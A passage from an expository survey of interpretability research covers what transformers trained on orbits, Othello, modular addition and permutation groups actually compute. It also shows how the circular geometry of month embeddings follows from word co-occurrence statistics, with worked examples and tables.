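| Galaxy 1 | $\left[\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right]\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| Galaxy 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| Galaxy 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas do not include distance. They imply that the pull on a planet stays the same throughout its orbit, whereas under Newton's law it falls to a quarter when the distance doubles.

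Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it used a different law for each sample, but this reads a lot into the formulas. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned model and the same kind of solar system, and symbolic regression returns its best formula even when none fits well. These formulas are better evidence that the predictions follow no simple law than that the model computes something like the cosine of a cosine. The regression method was sound, because it recovered Newton's law all five times from an oracle that predicted forces by looking up the two most similar known states.

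The oracle had an advantage, however, because it received the masses. A light planet and a heavy one follow nearly the same orbit around a much heavier star, so it is almost impossible to infer the planet's mass from its orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the mass ratio can be inferred from the motions. Symbolic regression then gave $m_1/e^r$, which is simpler but still wrong.

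In a small additional test, three language models from 2025 were given a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions for the remaining points were poor. Failing the test means that a model did not apply Newton's law to this task. The model may still contain some trace of the law, since its training text included plenty of physics.

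### Enough of the board to make a legal move

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, a board game whose state is the arrangement of discs on 64 squares. A transformer trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move 99.9% of the time, but its probe scores were only 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB. An untrained transformer fine-tuned on the same small datasets scored 0.71 and 0.84.

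Part of the explanation is that different boards can allow the same moves, and next-move prediction only rewards getting the legal moves right. The trained model distinguished boards less well when their legal moves were the same (0.46) than when they differed (0.63). When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

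Training on moves still helped, though the probe scores alone would not have shown it. With a larger set of labels, the trained transformer learned to identify which player had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one.

### Does fine-tuning destroy what it is meant to measure?

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so a bad result may describe the fine-tuned copy and not the original. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment to test this. They left the transformer unchanged and trained a linear probe to read the force from its internal activity. These are the results on 50 test sets unlike the training data:

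| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the unchanged model | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 | 81.5% |

Full fine-tuning weakened the model's internal record of speed and distance but left its record of mass intact. Internò and colleagues attribute this to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That may explain the poor arrows for our solar system, which has only one star, but not the strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues obtained those after fine-tuning on stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

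Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested models that predicted a simulated supernova poorly. A linear probe could not recover the energy of the gas from them, with an average error of about 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, because the models learned the new task from the labels.

Internò and colleagues chose which layer the linear probe would read by comparing scores on the same 50 test sets, so 0.91 is probably a little high. Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave $1/r^2$ plus an extra term involving the distance and the star's mass, which is closer to Newton's law but does not match it.

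A quantity can be readable even from a model that has learned nothing. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) used videos of a swinging pendulum to study DreamerV3, a network that learns to predict how a scene will change. A frictionless pendulum's energy stays constant, so Bao searched the network's activity for a quantity that stayed constant during each swing. The correlation between this quantity and the true energy was about 0.97 in three trained networks, but it ranged from 0.17 to 0.91 in six networks with random weights. The search allowed complicated combinations of the activity, so it could find more by chance than a linear probe could.

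Bao therefore added two controls. Networks trained on a pendulum with friction, which loses energy, yielded no such constant quantity. Bao also intervened in the original networks while they predicted 50 steps ahead, adjusting their activity to keep the recovered quantity constant. This reduced the prediction error by 2.9% to 3.5%, while holding a random quantity constant usually increased it. The effect is small, and in one of the three networks several random quantities worked better than the recovered one. Still, the intervention provides evidence about what the network uses, which a probe cannot.

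Vafa and colleagues tested adaptation instead of reading the activity because people use such models as starting points for new tasks, and because many quantities may be readable from the activity, which doesn't show which one the model relies on. Their probe is a good test of whether pretraining helps a model learn Newtonian tasks from a few labels, but it can't reliably show what the model contained beforehand, because the result also depends on the fine-tuning.

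### Ellipses instead of forces

A model may also predict orbits well without using forces. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated which training assumptions lead to which solution.

They first found a problem with the 7,000 bins. The transformer starts with unrelated random codes for neighbouring bins, so it has to learn from data which bins are close together. In the model released by Vafa and colleagues, a linear probe recovered the bins' true coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. A circular orbit turned into four blurred clouds, which makes it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force. In small experiments with sine waves, keeping the same quality with twice as many bins required about 2.2 times as much data.

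Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates. At first this made long predictions much worse, because small errors accumulated until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the network to correct such errors, and it then outperformed the best networks with bins.

What the network learned depended on how many past positions it could see. The table gives the approximate $R^2$ of linear probes for two kinds of quantity:

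| Past positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.999 |

The network given 100 positions represented the ellipse almost perfectly, as Kepler would have described it, while the network given only two represented the force. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's location and velocity, and the force determines how the velocity changes. The network with 100 positions predicted better because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, so training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's solution here.

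The force scores need careful interpretation. If $x_{t-1}$, $x_t$ and $x_{t+1}$ are three successive positions, the acceleration is approximately

$$\frac{x_{t+1} - 2x_t + x_{t-1}}{(\Delta t)^2}.$$

In suitable units, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 has a true acceleration of −1 towards the sun. With time steps of 0.2, as in Liu and colleagues' data, the positions before and after $x_t = 1$ are both $\cos 0.2 \approx 0.980$, and the formula gives −0.997. So if a network finds the next position by continuing an ellipse, and its activity contains all three positions, a linear probe may be able to calculate the force from that activity even though the network never used the force.

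The setting was also simpler than the original one. Every planet orbited the same star, so the networks never had to learn how the force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues used only probes to identify the two solutions and did not test them by intervening on the networks.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and added physical information in other ways. One version of their transformer was also trained to predict each planet's angular momentum. This quantity, proportional to $x v_y - y v_x$ for a planet at $(x, y)$ with velocity $(v_x, v_y)$, stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, the extra task reduced the average squared error of 128-step forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14. The average error was 2.02 with a control task based on a quantity that is not conserved, but the angular-momentum version had a lower error than this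 control in only three of the five runs.

Christou and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on 25 force labels per orbit. The cosine similarity between predicted and true forces averaged 0.34 for the plain transformer and 0.54 for the best version, which predicted movements relative to the star and was also trained to predict changes in its own internal activity. Another version, which compared the positions and movements of the two bodies directly, forecast ordinary orbits better but predicted forces less accurately. The force results come from a single pretraining run, so the ranking is tentative.

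### What to expect from an explanation of an orbit model

A model that accurately predicts data governed by a law may not have learned that law. Suppose a researcher computes a saliency map for Liu and colleagues' network, given 100 past positions as input. Under Newton's law, the next position depends only on the last two, so she expects the map to highlight those. If the network instead uses Kepler's method and fits an ellipse, a faithful map may spread over the whole orbit. She would then reject a correct explanation because she expected the network to use Newton's method.

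Reading the right quantities from the activity would not show that the model has learned the law either. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, demonstrate this with a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. They gave a planning program the exact state of the cart but added random errors to its predictions. Probes recovered the state perfectly however large the errors were, but the program's performance declined. They propose testing the predictions directly by checking for equivariance, which means that letting the real system move and then encoding the result should give the same internal state as encoding first and letting the model predict the movement.

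This test would expose bad predictions, but it would not distinguish between two methods that both predict well. To make the methods disagree, the researcher could give the simulated planet a sudden push halfway through the recording. Newton's method needs only two positions after the push to find the new orbit, whereas an ellipse fitted to the whole recording would still be influenced by the old one. If the network switched to the new orbit immediately, that would be strong evidence that it uses a local rule like Newton's. If it did not, it might be fitting ellipses, or it might have failed only because no planet in its training data had ever been pushed.

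## Networks trained on modular addition and permutations

Some tasks have a regularity as exact as a physical law but are small enough for researchers to analyze the whole network. One is modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face, where five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. On a clock with $p$ hours numbered from 0, adding $a$ and $b$ gives the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$. The hours form a group under this addition, as the shifts of a heartbeat recording do.

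The group S5, which contains the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, is a harder case. Two rearrangements are combined by doing one after the other, and the order matters. Swapping the first two letters of ABCDE and then the second and third gives BCADE, while the reverse order gives CABDE. For both groups, the training data come from a complete table of right answers, and small networks can learn the table perfectly.

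### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table for $p = 113$. It memorised these pairs quickly but failed on the rest for about 10,000 passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100% accuracy. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. From the finished network's weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out the following algorithm:

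1. The network turns each number into Fourier components, $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ with $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, for a few frequencies $k$. This places the numbers around a circle.
2. It multiplies sines and cosines to get the angle of the sum. With $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, the rule is
$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$
and a similar rule gives the sine.
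3. It gives each possible answer $c$ a score, the weighted sum of $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$ over its frequencies, and chooses the highest.

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. For example, with $p = 7$, the sum of 5 and 4 is 2:

| Frequency | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 | c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
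| 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The best wrong answer is 0.38 behind the correct one with one frequency and 3.5 behind with all three, because each frequency boosts different wrong answers and their errors cancel.

The problem is worse for $p = 113$, where any single frequency gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer eight away from the right one scores almost as high on frequency 14, but only 1.4 out of 5 when all five frequencies are added with equal weights. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) prove in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of $p$. By their formula, six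 randomly chosen frequencies for $p = 113$ have at least a 90% chance of putting the right answer ahead of every wrong one by more than a tenth of the maximum score.

### Removing the frequencies

The five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues then intervened on the network to see whether it needed them:

| Intervention | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
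| Remove any one of the five frequencies from the scores | Large increase |
| Remove any other frequency from the scores | No harm |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | Falls by 70% |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas in sines and cosines | Rises by 3% |
| Remove the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the five frequencies | Rises from almost zero to 5.27 |

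Guessing uniformly would give a loss of 4.73, so the network did worse than guessing after the last intervention. The 70% fall suggests that the parts that the explanation left out were mostly noise.

The account also helped to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies at different stages of training and measured the loss on the training pairs. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them raised the loss by a growing amount, although accuracy on new pairs was still low. The network was therefore building the algorithm long before its accuracy on new pairs jumped, which happened as it lost what it had memorised.

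### The clock and the pizza

These interventions are strong evidence that the network depends on the five frequencies, but weaker evidence about how it combines them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks with the same circles can add in another way. They call Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock and the alternative the pizza.

The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies towards 8. Both pairs add up to 4, and both midpoints lie on the line from 2 to 8. Every sum has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to find which slice of the pizza the midpoint is in. Algebraically, the midpoint is

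$$\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

Its direction gives half the angle of the sum, possibly reversed. To double the angle, the network can use the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$. Absolute values are easy for it, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The score for answer $c$ becomes

$$\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

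which is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the numbers. The factor is zero for opposite numbers. For instance, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre of the clock, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Several circles with different frequencies compensate for this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

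Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers trained on addition with $p = 59$, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which treats both numbers alike. They measured whether the scores respond in the same way to changes in either number, as they should if the network uses only the midpoint. This symmetry was 0.99 with constant attention and 0.33 with ordinary attention. When they kept only one circle of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula 75%. With three circles, the constant-attention network was right 91% of the time and failed mainly on nearly opposite numbers, while the ordinary network was still always right.

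The two kinds of network can be told apart by testing their formulas' different predictions about opposite numbers. Removing a frequency would not distinguish them, because it would damage either kind. Some networks fit neither formula. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers met Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion for circles, and others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve.

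Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They model the input to each neuron in the first hidden layer as

$$\cos(w_k a + \phi) + \cos(w_k b + \psi),$$

where the phases $\phi$ and $\psi$ are fixed for each neuron. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the inputs to the layer contain only the sum of the two points on the circle, which fills a disc as in the pizza. If the phases are independent, the inputs preserve both positions, and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The clock would instead need a ring that depends only on $a+b$.

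Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the networks published by Zhong and colleagues and found the pizza algorithm's disc in both the network with ordinary attention and the one with constant attention. Across hundreds of new networks, the two kinds of attention produced almost identical distributions of phases. A torus appeared only when the network received the two numbers side by side, without adding or mixing them first. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

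This is good evidence against the claim that ordinary attention has already produced the clock's ring before the hidden layer. It is weaker evidence that the two networks compute the same way throughout, because the disc describes only one stage. The ordinary network's scores depended much less on the difference between the two numbers, which a shared disc does not explain.

### Matrices for permutations

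The elements of S5 can't all be matched to rotations of a single circle, but they can still act like rotations. A representation assigns a matrix to every element of a group, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination, $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. An irreducible representation does not split into smaller ones. For modular addition, the matrices rotate the plane by multiples of $2\pi k/p$, so each frequency is a different representation.

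The simplest useful representation of S5 is the sign, which is 1 if a permutation consists of an even number of swaps and −1 if the number is odd. Another, the standard representation, comes from the 5-by-5 matrices that rearrange a list of five numbers. These matrices never change a list of five equal numbers, and leaving out the direction along which such lists lie gives 4-by-4 matrices.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, propose that networks look up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiply them and give answer $c$ the score

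$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. In the standard representation, this score is the number of objects that $c$ puts in the same place as $ab$, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, an answer that is wrong by one swap scores 2, and one that puts every object in the wrong place scores −1. For modular addition, the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so Nanda and colleagues' algorithm is a special case.

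In the S5 network they studied most closely, the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and removing the rest did not change the loss. The representations a network learned depended on its random starting weights. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the algorithm has been proved to give the right answers, but that the evidence that trained networks use it is empirical.

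### Cosets for the same networks

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network on the same task but reached a different explanation, based on subgroups. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as the 24 permutations that leave object 5 in place 5. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed permutation gives a coset. For example, the 24 permutations that move object 5 to place 1 form a coset, and five such cosets, one for each place, divide up all 120 permutations.

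Stander and colleagues found that almost every neuron received nearly the same input from all permutations in the same coset. In one of their examples, a neuron checks whether object 5 ends up in place 1. If the permutation applied first moves object 5 to place $i$, the neuron receives $2i - 6$. If the permutation applied second moves the object in place $j$ to place 1, the neuron receives $6 - 2j$. The total,

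$$(2i-6) + (6-2j) = 2(i-j),$$

is zero exactly when $i = j$, which means that object 5 ends up in place 1. ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the opposite signs. Together they give $2|i-j|$, and any positive value rules out the answers that put object 5 in place 1. The 25 combinations of object and place are enough to identify the permutation.

Both explanations describe real patterns in the weights and include causal experiments. However, Chughtai and colleagues do not explain how the neurons multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues explain when a neuron's total is zero, but many sets of weights would satisfy that condition, and some would give wrong answers.

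### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, tested the explanations by asking how much each one helps to prove about a network's accuracy. A program receives the network's weights and an explanation of them, and returns a percentage that the accuracy cannot be below. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is false. The program works in four steps:

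1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network.
2. For each pair of inputs, it calculates a lower limit on the idealised network's margin, the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction.

If the margin is at least 10 and the difference between the networks can reduce it by at most 6, the real network must be right. If the difference could reduce it by 12, the program has proved nothing about that pair. A false explanation normally gives an idealised network that is far from the real one, and so a low percentage.

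Running the real network on all 14,400 pairs gives its exact accuracy without any explanation. The proof therefore also has to be faster than this exhaustive check. An explanation can make it faster by showing that many cases are alike, so the program does not have to examine each one.

Wu and colleagues first revised the explanation. The standard representation permutes five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. They found that each neuron belongs to a pair of these points, $b$ and $b'$. For input permutations $x$ and $y$, its activity is

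$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big[b\cdot\rho(x)a - a\cdot\rho(y)b'\big],$$

where $a$ is a vector shared by all 25 pairs. The neuron multiplies this by $-b\cdot\rho(z)b'$ and adds the result to the score for answer $z$. Since permutations only exchange the five points, the sum over all pairs depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$. Changing the inputs therefore rearranges the scores without changing their values, and one run of the idealised network is enough to check all 14,400 pairs.

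The revised account explains both earlier findings. Each neuron uses a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. The 24 permutations that move a particular one of the five points to the same place form a coset, and they all give the neuron the same input, as Stander and colleagues observed. The account also explains why networks learn the standard representation more often than the four-dimensional representation obtained by multiplying it by the permutation's sign. The standard representation needs only five points and 25 neurons, while the other needs at least ten points and 100 neurons.

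Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and computed the bounds:

| Method | Average lower bound on accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive check | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | Not reported |
| Revised account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The revised account's 50.4% is an average of bounds that were nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit the account. In some, the vector $a$ varied from pair to pair, and these networks also had larger weights and a higher loss. Others lacked neurons for some of the pairs. Among the 55 networks with neither defect, the average bound was 91.7%. This figure somewhat overstates the account's success, because Wu and colleagues began their search for defects with the networks that had failed.

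A bound of zero is much weaker evidence against an explanation than a high bound is for one. The program makes worst-case assumptions about everything an explanation leaves open, so a true but incomplete explanation can fail. The coset pattern was present in all the networks Wu and colleagues examined, but the program could not use it to prove anything about their accuracy. The causal experiments here could instead support a wrong explanation. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' experiments on a network that the coset account could not describe, the results still favoured the account.

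### Attempts at a common theory

McCracken and colleagues extend the idea of cosets to modular addition. On a clock with six hours, the pairs {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} are cosets, but a clock with a prime number of hours has no useful ones. In networks trained on a prime clock, each neuron responds to a run of neighbouring numbers on its own circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. They argue that clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks all combine several of these runs to identify the answer, and they conjecture that networks trained on other groups do the same.

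The evidence covers many architectures and sizes, and in addition modulo 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that match exact cosets. But the idea fits nearly every network built from neurons that respond to a wave and are inactive below some level, because any such neuron is active on a run of neighbours. It describes what the networks have in common but doesn't explain how a particular one computes its answer.

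*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a proof to explain where the representations come from. When a two-layer network learns the complete table of any finite group, early training drives each neuron, with probability 1, to a single irreducible representation and its complex conjugate. The neuron's weights also take the form $u\cdot\rho(x)v$ for two vectors $u$ and $v$, as in Wu and colleagues' account. The theorem does not require those vectors to belong to a small set that the group permutes, so it does not explain the cosets.

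The proof uses squared activations instead of ReLU and an approximation of the loss that holds while the scores are small. Because the network is trained on the whole table, the proof does not cover generalisation to new pairs. For modular addition with an odd number of hours, it predicts that a very wide network gives 2 points to $a+b$ and 1 point each to $2a$ and $2b$, apart from a constant and a scale factor. The simple sum of cosines does not make this prediction. When adding 5 and 4 with $p = 7$, the right answer, 2, would get 2 points, and the wrong answers 3 and 1 would get 1 point each.

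*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) tests exact predictions for S5. With only the sign representation and the trivial one, which assigns 1 to everything, a network can determine only whether the answer is even or odd. That leaves 60 equally good candidates, so accuracy over the whole table should be 1/60. Without the sign, it should be 1/120. The predicted number of correct answers on the pairs left out of training varies slightly with the choice of pairs, and the trained networks matched it exactly for every random start. This is strong evidence that the representations determine what information the network has, though not how its neurons process it.

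Researchers can also miss a regularity by looking for it in the wrong mathematical group. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found a simple algorithm by ordering the numbers as successive powers of a single number, so that multiplying them means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, their product is $3^5$, which is 5. With the numbers in this order, a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 used only a few frequencies, and its neurons formed clear clusters by frequency.

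## Months on a circle: predicting a model's geometry from its text

When researchers plot a language model's internal activity for the names of the months, the twelve points often form a circle in calendar order. The networks trained on modular addition learned circles because their task was arithmetic on a circle. A language model only learns to predict words, so its circle most likely comes from the way people write about months. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues measured a regularity in text and derived the circle from it. Researchers can therefore predict the geometry before they look at the model, then compare their analysis with the prediction.

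### From word counts to coordinates

The simplest language models are word embeddings, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers. Programs such as word2vec learn these lists from how often words appear near each other. Let $P_i$ be the probability of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear together in a short stretch of text. Karkada and colleagues combine them into a normalised co-occurrence:

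$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

It is 0 when two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they appear together three times that often.

Their central assumption is that for words on a cycle, only the distance between them matters:

$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,\tilde C\big(\mathrm{dist}(x_i, x_j)\big),$$

where $x_i$ is the position of word $i$ in the year and $\tilde C$ is some function. Distance runs the shorter way round, so December and January are one month apart. $M_{ij}$ then depends only on the distance $d$ too, and becomes a function $C(d)$. January and February have the same value as November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. In the table of all twelve months, each row is the row above it shifted by one place.

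Earlier work had shown that word embeddings approximately reproduce the strongest eigenvectors of $M$. An eigenvector is a pattern that a matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. When a table has translation symmetry, its eigenvectors are waves. Take the pattern $\cos(\omega i)$, with $\omega = 2\pi k/n$, which completes $k$ cycles over $n$ words. The two words at distance $d$ on either side of word $i$ have the same weight $C(d)$, and

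$$\cos(\omega(i+d)) + \cos(\omega(i-d)) = 2\cos(\omega d)\cos(\omega i).$$

Each such pair contributes a multiple of $\cos(\omega i)$, so the matrix returns the same wave multiplied by

$$\lambda_k = \sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k d}{n},$$

where the sum goes once round the cycle.

Their main proposition turns these waves into coordinates. If $n$ equally spaced words on a cycle satisfy the assumption, and the embedding has enough dimensions to reproduce $M$, then the principal components of the embeddings (the directions in which the points vary most) are Fourier components. For each $k$ below $n/2$, word $i$ has the two coordinates

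$$\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_k}{n}}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k i}{n},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k i}{n}\right).$$

If $n$ is even, each word has one more coordinate, $\sqrt{\lambda_{n/2}/n}$, whose sign alternates from word to word. The simplest version of the proposition also assumes that $M$ has no negative eigenvalues.

### Four seasons by hand

Suppose the normalised co-occurrence is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. The table for spring, summer, autumn and winter has four eigenvectors:

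| Wave | Pattern | Eigenvalue | Size in the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2 | Removed by centring |
| One cycle, cosine | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | √(2 × 0.8/4) ≈ 0.63 |
| One cycle, sine | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | √(2 × 0.8/4) ≈ 0.63 |
| Alternating | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2 | √(0.2/4) ≈ 0.22 |

Spring is therefore at (0.63, 0, 0.22), summer at (0, 0.63, −0.22), autumn at (−0.63, 0, 0.22) and winter at (0, −0.63, −0.22). Seen from above, the seasons lie on a circle of radius 0.63. Seen from the side, spring and autumn are higher than summer and winter, so the circle bends into a saddle shape. As a check, the dot product of spring and summer is −0.05, which equals their co-occurrence of 0.5 minus the table's average of 0.55.

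The circle stands out only if co-occurrence falls gradually with distance, which makes the slowest wave the strongest. Symmetry alone is not enough. If different seasons appeared together only as often as chance predicts, the values would be 1, 0 and 0, and the table would be just as symmetric. But all four eigenvalues would be 1, the seasons would all be equally far apart, and no circle would dominate. For months, Karkada and colleagues found that the decline in co-occurrence is close to exponential. The sizes of the waves are then approximately proportional to $1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}$, where $k_n = \pi n$ for the wave with $n$ cycles a year and $\sigma$ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls.

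An analysis of the months can therefore be checked for more than a circle. The months should be in order and about 30 degrees apart, and the next two components should complete two cycles a year and be smaller than the first two.

### Months in Wikipedia and in a language model

Karkada and colleagues counted the words in 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles and computed embeddings for the 25,000 most common words. The table for the months was close to symmetric, and they estimated $\sigma$ from it. They plotted the predicted shape next to the Wikipedia embeddings and the activity of Gemma 2 2B on the prompt "The month of the year is" followed by a month. Both showed the predicted circle. When they treated each of the 365 dates as a single word, the dates also followed the predicted curves.

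The comparison with Gemma is mostly visual. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured the match numerically for word embeddings in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, using a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. They averaged the table's entries over all pairs of months the same distance apart, and these averages explained 87% of the variation in the original entries. They used these averages to predict the first four coordinates of every month. After they rotated the predictions to align with the embeddings, the average cosine similarity was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month names. The shuffled result shows how much of the match the rotation could produce by itself.

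The prediction and the embeddings both came from the same table, so the 0.96 mainly shows that the table's departures from symmetry have little effect on the prediction's accuracy. The departures still appear in the eigenvalues of the yearly circle's two components, which were 2.17 and 1.59 but would be equal under exact symmetry.

"May" needed special treatment because it is usually a verb and appeared about six times as often as any other month. Storan and colleagues kept only the occurrences next to a number or another month (about 16%), which raised the average similarity from 0.90 to 0.96. A language model can make this distinction itself. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma only the name of a month, May stayed out of place in every layer. With the longer prompt, it moved towards its place on the circle from layer to layer.

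The same theory covers sequences that do not wrap around, such as the years from 1700 to 2020. It predicts an open curve for these years, which appeared in both the embeddings and Gemma. The curve from the embeddings has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that those years are not interchangeable with others. Gemma processes numbers one digit at a time, so years with the same last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, also produced similar activity. For US states, the strongest component of Gemma's activity separated two-token names, such as New York, from one-token names, and only the later components followed geography. These effects come from how the model divides up its input, so word counts cannot predict them.

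### A circle without any pairs of months

To test whether the circle comes from how often months appear together, Karkada and colleagues set all 144 month-by-month entries in the Wikipedia table to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. This stands in for deleting every sentence that mentions two months. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order, and their similarities nearly matched the removed values.

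The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a latent variable, the time of year $t$, which is never written down but affects which words appear:

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big[1 + g(t - t_i)\big].$$

Here $t_i$ is the time of year when word $i$ is most common, and $g$ is highest at zero. Averaging over the year gives a co-occurrence that depends only on $t_i - t_j$, so the symmetry follows from the model and no longer has to be assumed. The symmetry holds for every seasonal word, not just the months. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, but the effect of changing 144 entries does not. An embedding with far fewer dimensions than words keeps only the strongest waves, which the missing entries barely affect.

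A small experiment supports this account. Karkada and colleagues built a table from the twelve months and only ten seasonal words, again with zeros for all pairs of months, and recovered the circle. When they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead, the months had no clear order.

The result means that a researcher should treat the seasonal pattern across the whole vocabulary as the known regularity, rather than the table of months alone. The table reflects the seasons, but the other words contain enough evidence of them to replace it. Editing only the table is therefore a poor test of whether the circle comes from text. A better test also removes the seasonal pattern from the other words, as the experiment with number words does.

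### Chords in Bach

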